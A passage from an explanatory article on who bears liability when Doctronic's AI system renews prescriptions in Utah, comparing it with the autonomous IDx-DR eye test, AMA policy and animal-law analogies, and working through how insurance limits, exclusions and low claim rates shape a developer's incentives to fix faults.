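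TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, had criticised the contract as murky about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Preserving patients' right to sue doesn't settle what they must prove. Courts can compare a doctor's conduct with that of a reasonably careful doctor, but they have little precedent for deciding whether an AI system was negligent. Europe's new product liability rules don't require proof of negligence.

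According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Doctronic's insurance policy holds the system to the same standard of accountability as a physician. The article doesn't name the insurer or give a payout limit or any exclusions. The agreement signed in October 2025 doesn't mention insurance, but Utah now says that companies must carry malpractice cover for AI-related risks or insure themselves.

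### The eye test whose maker accepted liability

An older precedent for a developer taking responsibility is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's results when clinics use it as intended.

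The eye test developer's position differs from Doctronic's in two ways. First, it tested its software before selling it, in a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 89.5% of those who didn't. Specialist readers supplied the correct answers from separate, more detailed images, whereas Doctronic's reviewers worked from the AI's own interview. Second, the eye test has a narrow task with two possible results, so an insurer can estimate how often it will fail. Doctronic's system makes decisions on about 190 drugs for patients who may take several at once.

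The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI are best placed to manage the risk of system failure or misdiagnosis. Under its policy, they must therefore accept liability for it, for example by carrying insurance and stating their liability in their contracts. Doctors benefit from this policy, but the reasoning is sound when a doctor has no chance to check the result. Digital Diagnostics meets the policy, while Doctronic's terms as they stood in May did not. The AMA does not regard liability as sufficient. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said AI that practises medicine alone should meet the same high standards as people and doubted that it could, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

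### Dogs, wolves and software

Under the Harvard test of control, which is modelled on medieval animal law, Doctronic would also be liable in phase 3 because it sets the questions, the escalation rules and the timing of updates, while the named physician controls almost nothing.

Under the common law, liability for an animal can also depend on what its keeper knew. Traditionally, the keeper of a wolf is liable for any harm it does, however careful he was. A dog's owner is liable regardless of care only if he knew the dog was dangerous, and otherwise the victim has to prove carelessness. If courts treated Doctronic's system like a dog, a report from security researchers could count as knowledge of the danger and make the company liable for later harm even if it was careful. That would encourage developers to fix faults, but it might also discourage them from commissioning such tests. Treating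 the system like a wolf would avoid this problem, because the developer would be liable whether or not it had tested the system.

The dog analogy is limited because a developer, unlike a breeder, can change its product's behavior overnight, and a faulty update can reach every patient at once, while a dog bites one person at a time. The company that made the update may also not be the one whose name is on the service.

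### How insurance could change the developer's incentives

Fear of blame can only make a reviewer read each case more carefully, but a developer worried about paying for injuries can fix the fault for every patient. Suppose Doctronic renews 100,000 prescriptions a year, 100 of them are wrong, and two of those cause serious injuries that cost $500,000 each. The company would expect to pay $1 million for injuries and collect $400,000 in renewal fees. Spending $200,000 on an improvement that halves the errors would save it $500,000, so it has a strong reason to make the improvement.

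If an insurer pays the claims, it keeps the savings from a safer system unless it lowers the developer's premium. To do so, it could require independent samples, security tests and notice of software updates. But insurers have little claims history for AI prescribing, so early premiums may depend more on guesswork than on measured errors.

The incentive also shrinks when injured patients don't file claims. If only one in five sued in this example, the expected bill would fall to $200,000. The same improvement would then save $100,000, which is less than it costs. The real share may be much lower. The Harvard Medical Practice Study found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals in 1984 filed a claim. Regulators therefore need to look for injuries themselves, and could fine a developer for harms that no patient has connected to its software.

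Policy limits matter most when one fault injures many people. American doctors commonly carry cover of $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If Doctronic had the same cover and a bad update seriously injured 20 patients, with claims averaging $500,000, the total would be $10 million and the company would have to pay $7 million itself, which a start-up may not have. Since a company can't lose more than it owns, it has less reason to guard against a disaster that would bankrupt it. Self-insurance, which Utah allows, gives patients even less protection, because the money comes from the company that may fail.

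Exclusions could leave other patients without compensation. An insurer might refuse claims that involve hacking, an update it hadn't approved, or a drug outside the state's list. Many malpractice policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the pilot ended and Doctronic stopped paying premiums, a patient who discovered kidney damage two years later might find that no policy covered her claim. She could still sue the physician named on her prescription, but that physician's insurer might refuse to pay for a renewal the physician never read. Utah could reduce these risks by setting a minimum payout, requiring cover that continues after the pilot, and publishing the exclusions before patients enrol.
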